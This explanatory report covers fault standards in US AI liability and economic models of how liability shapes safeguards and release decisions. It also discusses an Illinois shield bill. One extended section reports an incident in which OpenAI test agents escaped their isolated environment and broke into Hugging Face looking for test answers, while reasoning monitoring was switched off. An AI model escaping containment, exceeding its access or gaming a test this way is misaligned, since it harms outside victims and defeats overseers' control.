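# Fault Standards in AI Liability and Their Effect on Harmful Releases

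## What a victim must prove when an AI system causes harm

AI liability is the law that determines who pays when an AI system causes injury, property damage or other loss. In the United States, most of it is tort law, the part of civil law that lets injured people sue for compensation. Tort law comes mainly from judges' decisions and varies by state. Courts have so far decided few cases about the makers of general-purpose AI.

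Much of the argument over AI liability concerns the fault standard, meaning what must have been wrong with the defendant's conduct or state of mind before it has to pay. A developer (the company that builds or trains a system) might have to pay for every injury the system causes, only for those that reasonable care would have prevented, or only for those it knew were coming. The standard also affects a company's financial incentive to prevent accidents, because the company can expect to pay for them far less often under some standards than under others.

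### Duty, breach, causation and damage

The ordinary tort claim is negligence. The victim must first show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, which is usually easy. California's general rule, as restated in a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person. California State Assembly analysts add that the obligation not to injure others binds people "without contract". Other states follow the same principle. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

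Breach is harder to prove. The victim must show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable company would have, which a jury judges using expert opinion, safety statutes and industry customs. Makers of the most advanced AI have few settled customs, so both sides can argue about what reasonable care requires.

To prove causation, a victim must first show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, a test that *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) finds in most legal systems. That test alone would make people liable for very remote consequences, so courts also ask whether the harm was foreseeable. The victim must also prove damage, meaning a loss of a kind the law compensates. Bodily injury and broken property qualify easily. Emotional and reputational harm qualify less often, and American courts frequently refuse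 negligence claims for purely financial loss from people who had no prior relationship with the defendant. This is a problem for AI cases, since copied data and weeks of staff time spent on a clean-up are closer to financial loss than to physical injury.

Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove breach (that the defendant was careless). She must still prove everything else on this list, including that the defendant's system caused her loss.

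### Whom a victim can sue, and why strangers differ from customers

Several parties may face claims when an AI system causes harm. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's note to businesses, lists the developer, the vendor that packaged the model into a product, the business that used it (the deployer) and the employee who started it. When the harm is a hacked computer system, The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* adds the hacked company, whose customers might sue it for poor security. Defendants can also sue one another over who ultimately pays.

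An AI system is not a legal person, so a victim cannot sue it. This also means the victim cannot rely on the rule that makes an employer liable for wrongs an employee commits on the job, even if the employer hired, trained and supervised that employee perfectly. That rule does not cover software, as the law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, so the victim must prove fault in what the company's people did. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still contest causation and foreseeability and argue that someone else shares the blame, and the victim must still prove fault.

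Unlike strangers, customers have a contract with the provider, and they can often recover for breach without proving fault. A seller that fails to deliver what it promised is in breach however hard it tried. But the contract can also shift the risk to the customer. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a clause can determine what the customer recovers from the provider, but it cannot bind a passer-by or an unrelated company that never agreed to it.

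In the nineteenth century, a person hurt by a defective product could generally sue only the party she had bought it from. According to a history of products liability in Lawfare, *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) dismantled that limit. Today a stranger can sue the maker directly, and tort law is usually her only protection, so how well she is protected depends mostly on the fault standard. She could not bargain over the price of the risk or choose a more careful supplier, and she may not even learn that an AI system was involved.

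### The ladder of fault

Lawyers distinguish several grades of fault. The table runs from the one easiest for a victim to the one hardest.

| Rung | What the victim must show |
|---|---|
| Strict liability | The defendant's activity caused the harm, however careful the defendant was. |
| Product defect | A flaw in the product's manufacture, design or warnings caused the injury. |
| Negligence | The defendant did not take the care that a reasonable company would have taken. |
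| Gross negligence | The defendant departed from reasonable care to an extreme degree. |
| Recklessness | The defendant was aware of a serious and unjustified risk and went ahead. |
| Knowledge | The defendant actually knew of the danger. |
| Intent | The defendant acted on purpose to bring about the result. |

Product defect is hard to place in this order. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as strict in some respects and close to negligence in others, with the mix varying by state.

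The biggest difference between adjacent fault standards is between gross negligence and recklessness. A jury can find negligence or gross negligence by comparing the defendant's conduct with what a sensible company would have done. Recklessness and the standards above it require that somebody at the company was actually aware of the risk. A developer that never tested its model for a danger everyone else tests for may be grossly negligent, but it can truthfully say it did not know. A rule that covers what the defendant "should have known" is therefore close to negligence, even though it mentions knowledge.

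The terms for the higher fault standards are also used inconsistently. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, the law professor Ryan Calo said that a criminal case over an AI break-in would require at least recklessness, which he explained as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and proceeding anyway. Many courts would treat substantial certainty as knowledge, or even intent, and would require only conscious disregard of a serious risk for recklessness. How a bill defines the standard therefore matters more than which term it uses, and so does what the defendant must have known or disregarded. A developer may know that a model sometimes misbehaves without knowing that it is about to hurt a particular person.

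### Fault standard and standard of proof

People who complain of a "high threshold" in a liability law may mean that it requires a high degree of fault or that it sets a high standard of proof. The standard of proof is how convincingly the victim must show each fact. In most civil cases, the victim need only show that a fact is more likely true than not. Some issues require "clear and convincing" evidence, including, in many states, punitive damages (sums above the victim's loss, meant to punish). A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

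Suppose a jury thinks it 90 per cent likely that a developer skipped a check any reasonable company would have run, and 40 per cent likely that its managers knew of the danger. The victim wins under a negligence rule, and probably still wins if the law requires clear and convincing evidence. She loses if she must prove knowledge, even on the ordinary civil standard. If an internal email then raises the jury's estimate that the managers knew to 70 per cent, she can prove knowledge on the ordinary standard but may well lose if the evidence must be clear and convincing.

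The fault standard determines which fact the victim must prove, and the standard of proof determines how sure the jury must be of it. A stricter standard of proof helps defendants whenever the evidence is weak, whatever they did, while a stricter fault standard exempts some conduct from liability even when the evidence is conclusive. For example, if the victim must prove knowledge, a developer that admits to carelessness owes nothing. Criminal law usually makes both standards stricter, which is one reason the lawyers who have commented on AI break-ins expect civil suits to go further than prosecutions.

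### One event on every rung: the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They were looking for answers to the test. Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack, according to an outside investigation by the research institute METR (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). The agents downloaded four private code repositories (Avcioglu, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents*, 2026).

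According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main driver of the incident was a research model that the company kept for internal use and did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model the public could use, played a smaller part, also while running inside OpenAI's tests. The harm therefore did not depend on a release, and a liability rule that applied only once a model reached the public would not have covered it.

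Under **strict liability**, Hugging Face would need to prove only its loss, since OpenAI has said that its models did it. Weil argues that developing the most advanced AI should be treated like blasting and keeping wild animals, which remain dangerous even with reasonable care. Courts rarely add activities to this category. They also usually decline to apply this kind of strict liability to dangerous things that have left the maker's hands, but that obstacle is absent here because the models had never left OpenAI's.

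A **product defect** claim would be difficult because product law governs companies that sell or distribute products, and nobody had bought the model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face breach. At a Senate hearing on the breach, Senator Josh Hawley called for AI developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). That would do little for Hugging Face unless the law also broadened what counts as a sale.

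The main dispute in a real suit would probably be over **negligence**. OpenAI ran the models with reduced safeguards. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," the social scientist Hannes Cools said in KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*. Weil, writing in July, doubted that a court would find this unreasonable, since the tests were meant to show what a less constrained model could do and OpenAI had tried to isolate it. The case for negligence looks stronger after OpenAI's August account. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents reaching the internet against the rules. OpenAI's system for monitoring the models' written reasoning was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the version in place by August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, which is unusually good evidence of causation to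 have from a defendant.

OpenAI could answer that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws and that it could not have foreseen the escape. The second argument is weaker because Van der Merwe and colleagues had used almost this situation as a textbook example in 2024. In their example, a model under assessment inside the company writes a computer worm that escapes the test environment. OpenAI could also try to shift part of the blame, because the agents used login credentials already exposed online and weaknesses in Hugging Face's own software. Hugging Face would also have to put a figure on a compensable loss. The demand it has made does not do this. Instead of suing, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for the agents' full records and $100 million worth of computing power, as The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported.

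The strongest evidence of gross negligence is probably that OpenAI resumed the tests within days of a security incident on 5 July that the same agents had caused. But before resuming, OpenAI had blocked a known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected system. A jury might find these steps inadequate, though it is hard to call them an extreme departure from reasonable care.

**Recklessness** depends on who knew what. One team saw the warning signs in May, but OpenAI says the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the agents' unauthorised communication or understand what it meant. The result could therefore depend on whose awareness a court attributes to the company, and on whether the May team saw a danger to outsiders or only a nuisance in its own systems.

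A lawsuit is already testing the **knowledge** standard. In September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, which covers people who "knowingly" gain access without permission. It alleges that employees or officers caused the intrusion "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Wilful blindness means deliberately not looking into what one suspects. The group seeks an injunction and no damages, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*). If the group must show that staff knew of this break-in while it was happening, it has a serious problem, because OpenAI's alarms went off on 19 July, days after the agents had got in. If it only has to show that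 staff knew their agents were getting past restrictions, the May observations help its case considerably. The group also alleges that the agents themselves acted knowingly, and cites their written reasoning as evidence. It is unclear whether a court would treat that text as the company's state of mind. Congress may settle part of this through the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill announced in October that deals with hacking by AI agents.

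A victim could not prove **intent** on the known facts. The federal hacking statute requires intentional access, and nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI directed the agents to access Hugging Face. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Delangue himself as saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent".

The next developer will be in a somewhat different position from OpenAI, because Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed break-ins by their own models during testing. Calo expects that proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". For the July breach itself, OpenAI would almost certainly owe something under the lowest fault standard and almost certainly nothing under the highest, even if its staff's decisions were the same. Staff made those decisions, including whether to switch on the monitoring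 and whether to restart the tests, before Hugging Face lost anything, which raises the question of how far each standard would have changed them.

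## How liability affects the decision to release an AI system

Economists study release decisions with a model of accidents from the 1970s. In this model, the more a company spends on precautions, the less likely an accident is, and the law determines how much of the damage the company pays for. The company then chooses whatever costs it least. Applied to an AI developer, the model shows when a safeguard is worth buying and when a release stops being profitable, although some of its simplifications fit AI badly.

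### The Hand formula

The best-known statement of what reasonable care requires comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a Second Circuit case about a barge. In January 1944, the *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York harbour after workers from a tug carelessly adjusted its mooring lines. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull, and sank. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the man employed to look after the barge had gone ashore the previous afternoon. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had also been careless, which would reduce the damages it recovered.

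Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the severity of the injury if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner that omits a precaution is careless if B is less than P times L. Hand put no figures into the formula. He noted that the danger rises in a storm or a crowded harbour, conceded that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", and concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. The owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

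Weil points out in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* that P has to mean the reduction in probability that a precaution brings, because precautions rarely remove a risk altogether. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 4 per cent chance of causing an accident costing strangers $1 billion. A $15 million safeguard would cut the chance to 1 per cent. Expected harm would fall from $40 million to $10 million, so the safeguard would prevent $30 million of harm, twice what it costs, and a developer that skipped it would be negligent. A court that mistakenly used the full 4 per cent would require even a $35 million safeguard, which costs more than the harm it prevents.

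All the figures in this example, including those added below, are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. None comes from a real release.

### Why two very different rules can produce the same care

A court can use Hand's formula to judge a developer after an accident. Predicting what the developer will do beforehand is a separate problem, which Brown (1973) addressed in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability*. *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort* calls Brown's model the first formal economic model of torts.

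*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) sets out Brown's central result. If a company spends x on care, and the chance of an accident that does harm h is p(x), the total expected cost to society is x + p(x)h. This cost is lowest at some level of spending x*, beyond which another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm.

Under strict liability, the company pays for both its care and the harm. Its costs equal society's, x + p(x)h, so it chooses x*, the level of care that minimizes them. Under negligence, suppose the courts set due care at x*. The company has no reason to spend more, since x* already frees it from liability. If it spends less, it has to pay x + p(x)h, which is at least x* + p(x*)h and therefore more than x*. So it chooses x* again.

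Brown's result holds only if courts measure care accurately, every victim sues and recovers the full loss, and the company can pay. Brown also assumed that the parties are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average outcome. Anyone who argues that one of these rules makes developers more careful than the other has to say which condition fails.

The assumption that courts are accurate is the most doubtful of these for AI. Negligence, unlike strict liability, requires a court to work out how much care was right and how much the developer took. Suppose a cheaper safeguard costs $5 million but cuts the chance of an accident only to 3 per cent. If courts accept it as reasonable care, perhaps because every competitor uses it, a developer under negligence will buy it and do nothing more. Under strict liability, the developer would also expect to pay $30 million in damages, for a total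 of $35 million, so it would choose the better safeguard, which brings the total down to $25 million.

Courts can also err in the other direction. Shavell shows that companies that cannot predict small errors by the courts tend to take too much care, because a margin of safety protects them from a mistaken finding of negligence. If companies know that the courts' standard is far too high, they don't try to meet it. They take the level of care that would be best anyway and pay for the accidents.

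### When a developer buys the safeguard

Because victims do not always sue or win, the model also needs s, the probability that a victim sues, and q, the probability that a victim who sues wins.

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| p₀ | Chance of harm without the safeguard | 4% |
| p₁ | Chance of harm with the safeguard | 1% |
| H | Size of the harm | $1 billion |
| c | Cost of the safeguard | $15 million |
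| s | Chance that victims sue and prove causation | 0.6 |
| q | Chance that they prove the required fault against a developer that skipped the safeguard | 0.8 for negligence, 0.3 for recklessness |

Under strict liability, a developer that skips the safeguard expects to pay s·p₀·H. One that buys it pays c and still expects to pay s·p₁·H. It therefore buys the safeguard if

s(p₀ − p₁)H > c

With these figures the left side is $30 million times s, so strict liability works if s is above 0.5.

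Under a fault rule, a developer that skips the safeguard expects to pay s·q·p₀·H. One that buys it pays c and nothing more, because a careful developer is not liable for the accidents that still happen. It buys the safeguard if

s·q·p₀·H > c

Here the left side is $40 million times s·q, so a fault rule works if s·q is above 0.375.

At s = 0.6, the safeguard reduces the developer's expected damages by $18 million under strict liability and $19.2 million under negligence. Both savings exceed the safeguard's $15 million cost, so the developer buys it. Under a recklessness rule, the developer's expected liability without the safeguard is only $7.2 million, so it doesn't buy it. Skipping the safeguard saves the developer $7.8 million and increases the expected harm to strangers by $30 million.

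In this example, negligence and recklessness differ only in q, which is lower for recklessness because victims will often lack evidence of what the company's staff knew. A stricter standard of proof also lowers q. Larger awards could make up for a low q, but at s·q = 0.18 the developer would buy the safeguard only if it expected a court to award at least about $2.1 billion for a $1 billion accident. The cost of suing lowers s, and for a developer that could never pay $1 billion, H is smaller than the loss its victims suffer.

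Negligence gives a slightly stronger incentive than strict liability here, even though the developer pays less often under it, because buying the safeguard frees the developer from all $40 million of the risk. Under strict liability, buying it removes only the $30 million that the safeguard prevents. Negligence gives the stronger incentive whenever q exceeds (p₀ − p₁)/p₀, which is 0.75 in the example. At s = 0.48, for instance, the incentive is $15.4 million under negligence but $14.4 million under strict liability, and the developer buys the safeguard only under negligence. If s stays at 0.6 but q falls to 0.6, only strict liability leads the developer to buy the safeguard.

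This advantage of negligence depends on the formula's assumption that a careless developer pays for every accident, including the one in four that would have happened even with the safeguard. In principle, victims must show that the carelessness caused their harm. Shavell acknowledges both ways of measuring the harm and uses the broader one, mainly because courts often cannot determine which accidents due care would have prevented. If they could, the condition would become s·q(p₀ − p₁)H > c. Under negligence, the safeguard would then reduce the developer's expected liability by $14.4 million, slightly less than it costs, so the developer would skip it. With the same s, negligence could then never give a stronger incentive than strict liability.

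When a court cannot tell which accidents a safeguard would have prevented, the ordinary standard of proof gives victims either full damages or nothing. The safeguard in the example would have prevented three in four accidents, so every victim can show that it would more likely than not have prevented hers, and the $19.2 million figure stands. But if a safeguard cut the risk only from 4 to 2.5 per cent, it would have prevented three in eight accidents, and a developer that skipped it might owe nothing. This could be a serious gap in AI liability, since developers often rely on several partial safeguards together.

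Courts may also find against a developer that bought the safeguard. If r is the chance of that mistake, the condition under a fault rule is s(q·p₀ − r·p₁)H > c. With q = 0.8 and r = 0.2, the incentive is $18 million. A fault rule works by treating careful developers better than careless ones, so the incentive is much weaker when juries cannot tell them apart. If juries found fault half the time whether or not the developer bought the safeguard, buying it would save the developer only $9 million. Setting both q and r to 1 gives the strict liability formula.

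### Whether to release at all

So far we have assumed that the developer will release the model either way. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) distinguished how carefully people do something from how much of it they do, which he called the activity level. Under negligence, a driver who takes due care pays nothing to the pedestrians he still occasionally hits, so he has no financial reason to consider the risk to them when deciding whether to drive. Strict liability gives him a reason because he must pay for their injuries even if he was careful.

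For a business, the same effect works through prices. Under negligence, taxi firms that drive carefully don't have to pay for the accidents that still happen, so their fares can leave out that harm to pedestrians. Customers then take more rides than they would if fares covered it. An AI subscription would likewise be too cheap, because its price could leave out the harm that the system causes despite the developer's care.

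Suppose the release in the example would earn $20 million before the cost of the safeguard. With the safeguard, the developer keeps $5 million and strangers face $10 million of expected harm, so the release causes a net loss of $5 million, not counting benefits to others that the developer cannot charge for. Under negligence, the developer still releases the system. Under strict liability with full enforcement, the developer would lose $5 million, so it does not release it. The table shows the choice at s = 0.6.

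| Rule | Profit without safeguard | Profit with safeguard | What the developer does | Expected harm to strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recklessness | $12.8 million | $5 million | Releases without it | $40 million |
| Negligence | $0.8 million | $5 million | Releases with it | $10 million |
| Strict liability | −$4 million | −$1 million | Does not release | None |

In this example, moving from recklessness to negligence makes the release safer, and moving from negligence to strict liability stops it. The last result depends on how much the release earns. If it earned $22 million, a developer under strict liability would go ahead and make a profit of $1 million, even though the release would do $3 million more harm than good. Because victims recover only 60 per cent of the time, some harmful releases remain profitable even under strict liability.

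In principle, a court could find a developer negligent for releasing a model at all. Shavell doubts that courts could make such judgments well, since they would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive or how much an industry ought to produce. A jury in an AI case would have to compare all the model's benefits with all the harm it might cause. It is easier to judge whether the developer should have delayed the release. If the developer could have spent three more months testing, the lost revenue is the cost of a precaution, and a jury can weigh it against the risk.

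Courts may leave other choices unreviewed, as they do the activity level. Weil observes that courts rarely ask whether a driver should have taken a small car instead of a heavy one that is more likely to kill a pedestrian. The closest parallel for a developer may be the choice to publish a model's weights, which it cannot recall, instead of offering the model as a service it can switch off.

Shavell takes another example, safety research, from the legal scholar Richard Posner. If courts do not count research as part of due care, negligence gives companies too little reason to invest in it. Suppose research could cut the chance of an accident from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, preventing $8 million of expected harm. Under strict liability at s = 0.6, the developer would save $4.8 million in damages, but under negligence, a developer that already takes due care would save nothing.

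A negligence rule can also lead a company to keep an activity too small. Weil recounts an example from David Gilo and Ehud Guttel, in which a factory can prevent all its pollution with a $120 smokestack. At low output, the factory earns $1,000 and does $110 of harm, so it has no duty to build the smokestack, which costs more than the harm it would prevent. At high output, it earns $1,100 and would do $130 of harm, so it must build the smokestack, which leaves it $980. The factory therefore earns more by staying small and polluting, but society ends up with $890 instead of $980. A developer could similarly limit a release to just below the size at which a court would expect an expensive safeguard.

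Strict liability has a corresponding weakness in that victims who expect full compensation have less reason to protect themselves. Courts can reduce or refuse damages to careless victims, but this does not limit how often careful victims expose themselves to the risk. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on the two sides' care and the harm can give both sides the right incentives in every respect. Strict liability is the better choice where the injurer's activity matters more than the victim's. He uses this to explain why the law already applies it to wild animals and unusually dangerous activities, where one side does something distinctive and the other is going about ordinary life. That description fits a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car well, but is less apt for a company that hosts valuable code and decides how well to secure it.

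Customers need less protection than strangers if they understand the risk, because they will pay less for a dangerous product. If they know only the average risk across sellers, no seller gains by making its own product safer, so some liability is necessary, and either negligence or strict liability will do. If they underestimate the average risk, sellers take due care under either rule, but only strict liability raises the price enough to stop customers from buying too much.

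### Applying the models to AI

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, analyzes the same incentives in words for the developer, the deployer and the victim. His examples are a doctor who uses AI to read scans, a driver whose semi-autonomous car hits a cyclist, and a client who replaces a lawyer with an AI tool. The client chose to rely on AI, but the cyclist did not, and the patient may not know that the doctor used it.

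Herbosch favours making developers liable even to people who choose to use their AI systems. Users who knew the risks would pick better systems and rely on them only as far as was sensible, but developers cannot fully describe those risks because they cannot fully predict how their systems will behave. He thinks liability should probably be strict for complex systems such as autonomous vehicles, and reduced where the user was careless.

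Herbosch argues that the case for strict liability is stronger when the victim never chose the system. Making a cyclist bear a loss gives her no useful incentive if she did not know that AI was driving the car. He would give deployers a more flexible duty, which rises with what the developer has told them about the system's limits. He also wants liability to encourage further improvement once a system outperforms humans. He would therefore compare the outcome with what a reasonably good AI system could have achieved, as well as with what would have happened without AI. Where a system benefits people who do not pay for it, he suggests insurance schemes or public subsidies alongside strict liability, because simply cutting liability would shift losses back to victims who can do little to avoid them.

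Unpredictability also creates a problem for strict liability that Herbosch's argument does not remove. A developer chooses precautions based on its own estimate of the risk. If it thinks every risk in the running example is a quarter of its true size, the safeguard appears to save it only $4.5 million under strict liability and $4.8 million under negligence, so it skips the safeguard under both. An insurer with a better estimate could correct the mistake by charging a higher premium. As Shavell shows, insured companies still take proper care if their premiums depend on the precautions they take. But the insurer would have to judge the safety of an AI model, which is difficult.

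The running example treats a release as a single event, but a developer can also give a model to some people before others. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models that choice for AI that can find flaws in software. A lab decides how many weeks of exclusive access to its new model to give defenders. Defenders and an attacker then race over the same flaws. Defenders must find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. The attacker needs only to find the flaw and build a working exploit, or to work backwards from the patch. A better model raises the chance that each technical step succeeds in a given week.

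The game rests on strong assumptions. The attacker cares only about doing damage, the defender can see the attacker's progress, and the lab counts the defender's losses as its own, plus a penalty for each week of delay. Five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated the weekly success rates from benchmark results and other published evidence.

Giving both sides the same model helped the defender very little. As the shared model improved from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's losses hardly changed. Giving the defender a head start helped much more. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws, the lab's best choice was to give defenders a 24-week head start. That cut attack frequency to 0.27 and the defender's losses by 3.48 units, where one unit is a week's damage from an unpatched flaw. With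 one flaw, the typical best head start was only 12 weeks. Some head start was best in 80 to 95 per cent of the simulations for each pair of models, so the finding that a head start helps is much more certain than its best length. Anthropic similarly gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, and Mozilla used it to fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before any public release.

A court could apply Hand's formula to such a head start. At the assumed delay cost of 0.05 units a week, a 24-week head start costs the lab 1.2 units and saves the defender 3.48, so a lab that released to everyone at once would be negligent. However, Landolt and colleagues had no data on what delay costs a lab. They chose a value from the range in which the lab's best choice is a limited head start, and a higher cost would make that head start shorter.

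The game has no liability rule, so the lab delays release only because it cares about defenders' losses. A lab that lacked this concern and paid for none of the harm would consider only the cost of delay and release to everyone immediately. If that lab had to pay for 60 per cent of the defender's losses, it would choose roughly as if each week of delay cost two-thirds more than in the original game. Landolt and colleagues accept that a lab's own interests may lead it to choose too short a window, and leave the remedy to future work. Liability could be that remedy only if courts made labs pay for attacks that criminals chose to carry out with their models. Victims would find causation harder to prove in such cases than when a lab's own agents break in, so s, the share of losses the lab pays, could be well below 0.6.

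## The case for liability only when the developer knew or was reckless

In the previous section's example, a developer under a recklessness rule skipped a $15 million safeguard that would have prevented $30 million of harm. Supporters of such a rule have to explain why that would be acceptable. They mostly argue that negligence suits are a bad way to make developers careful, and that developers would accept disclosure or outside oversight in exchange for protection from those suits.

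### Why excuse a careless developer

A general-purpose model may have millions of users, and its developer does not choose what they do with it. If a user commits a crime with it, that user is the obvious wrongdoer, and the deployer or cloud provider may be closer to the harm than the developer. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) names cloud providers among those that could share responsibility. If the developer has published the model's weights, it may not even know that these companies and users exist.

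Under negligence, a victim could argue that the developer should have foreseen the misuse. This is easy to argue when the model is capable, because a tool that can write software can also write malicious software. To protect itself, a developer might have to monitor its customers closely or refuse whole categories of request, and most of the people it turned away would be honest. A recklessness rule would ease this pressure, since foreseeable misuse alone would not make the developer liable.

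Supporters also distrust juries on technical questions. Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI policy in 2025, has argued in his newsletter, *Hyperdimensional*, that tort law would leave judges and juries to set standards for AI one case at a time, after something had gone wrong. Psychologists have found some support for this worry. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. They told another group that a flood had happened and asked whether the city had been negligent to go without the precaution. About a quarter of those judging in advance wanted the precaution, but more than half of those judging afterwards found negligence. A recklessness rule would not remove this bias, because jurors who know how a release ended may also overestimate how clearly the company's managers saw the danger.

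The last argument is that the state with the most demanding courts could in effect set the rule for the whole country, because a developer usually releases the same model everywhere. Carmakers have faced this problem for decades. It may be worse for AI developers, who have few settled customs to follow, but it supports a single national rule more than a lenient one.

### Ball's proposal: oversight in exchange for protection

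Ball proposed an alternative to lawsuits in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government body would license private organisations to write safety standards, audit developers and certify those that met them. Developers could choose whether to take part, and certified developers would get a safe harbour from tort claims over harm that other people caused by misusing their models. A private organisation could withdraw a developer's certificate, and the government could withdraw the organisation's licence.

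Ball's safe harbour would not protect a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Because gross negligence is a lower threshold than recklessness, a developer could lose its protection even if nobody there knew of the danger. The safe harbour also covers only misuse by others, so it would not have affected a claim by Hugging Face against OpenAI, whose own agents did the damage.

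The main attraction of this scheme is that specialists would decide before a release, and so without hindsight, what careful development requires. Its main weakness is that developers could choose their certifier, so an organisation with easy standards might attract the most business. The government could close such an organisation down, but officials would first have to notice the problem, ideally before a disaster.

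### Illinois SB 3444

A bill introduced in Illinois in February 2026 would have required much less of developers. Under SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through someone's creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting with "no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

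These definitions fit the argument about misuse poorly. A terrorist who builds a weapon with a model's help is the kind of stranger supporters have in mind. But if an agent acts on its own, there may be no misuser to blame, and the developer may be the only party that could have prevented the harm. A criminal who personally directed a model through an attack on a power grid would fall outside the definition, so the bill would not protect the developer from a negligence claim.

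The threshold would also have produced an odd result for autonomous agents. A careless developer whose agent did $900 million of damage could owe all of it under ordinary negligence law, but could owe nothing if the agent did $1.1 billion. Supporters might reply that only the largest awards threaten a company's survival, but that would be a reason to cap damages, whereas the bill would have removed them entirely.

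To qualify, a developer had to publish its protocol and follow it before releasing the model. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of matters such as how the developer tests for critical harms, what level of risk triggers action, how it reduces risk and how it secures its unreleased weights. The bill set no minimum for any of these. For example, the developer had to state "whether and how" it would use third parties for testing, so it could apparently comply by stating that it would not. The transparency report, due at release, had to summarise the test results and what the developer had done about the risks it found. Developers could redact both documents to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information.

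The protocol also had to describe how the developer would monitor a model that it deployed itself. But the shield required the developer to follow the protocol only before release, so a developer that later abandoned its monitoring might have kept the shield unless a court found the abandonment reckless.

The bill contained several ways around the publication conditions:

- A developer did not have to meet them for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risk from one that it had already evaluated in a similar way.
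- A developer with a similar protocol could instead agree to follow the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which deals with codes of practice.
- Such a developer could also sign an agreement giving a US federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation, and allowing the government to release information about its evaluations of public models.

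The federal agreement comes closest to Ball's idea because an outside agency would examine the models, though it would not have to approve of what it found. The drafting is also loose. Read literally, the bill would treat a developer that took the European or federal route as having complied with the whole subsection that contains the shield, including its ban on recklessness. The bill's synopsis suggests that the drafters meant to replace only the publication conditions, and a court would probably read the bill that way.

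The bill did not define "recklessly". It required the developer to have recklessly caused the critical harm itself, so a developer that ignored a known risk of small thefts might argue that it never considered a billion-dollar loss. The bill also did not specify whether the victim had to prove recklessness or the developer had to disprove it. The burden of proof could decide many cases, because the developer would have most of the evidence.

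OpenAI supported SB 3444 in April. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* described this as a notable shift for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills. Anthropic opposed the bill, and in May OpenAI also rejected the safe harbour. On 22 May the state Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's page *SB3444* (2026). Illinois later adopted a different law, SB 315, which requires third-party audits from 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains that SB 315 gives victims no right to sue under it.

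### The RISE Act

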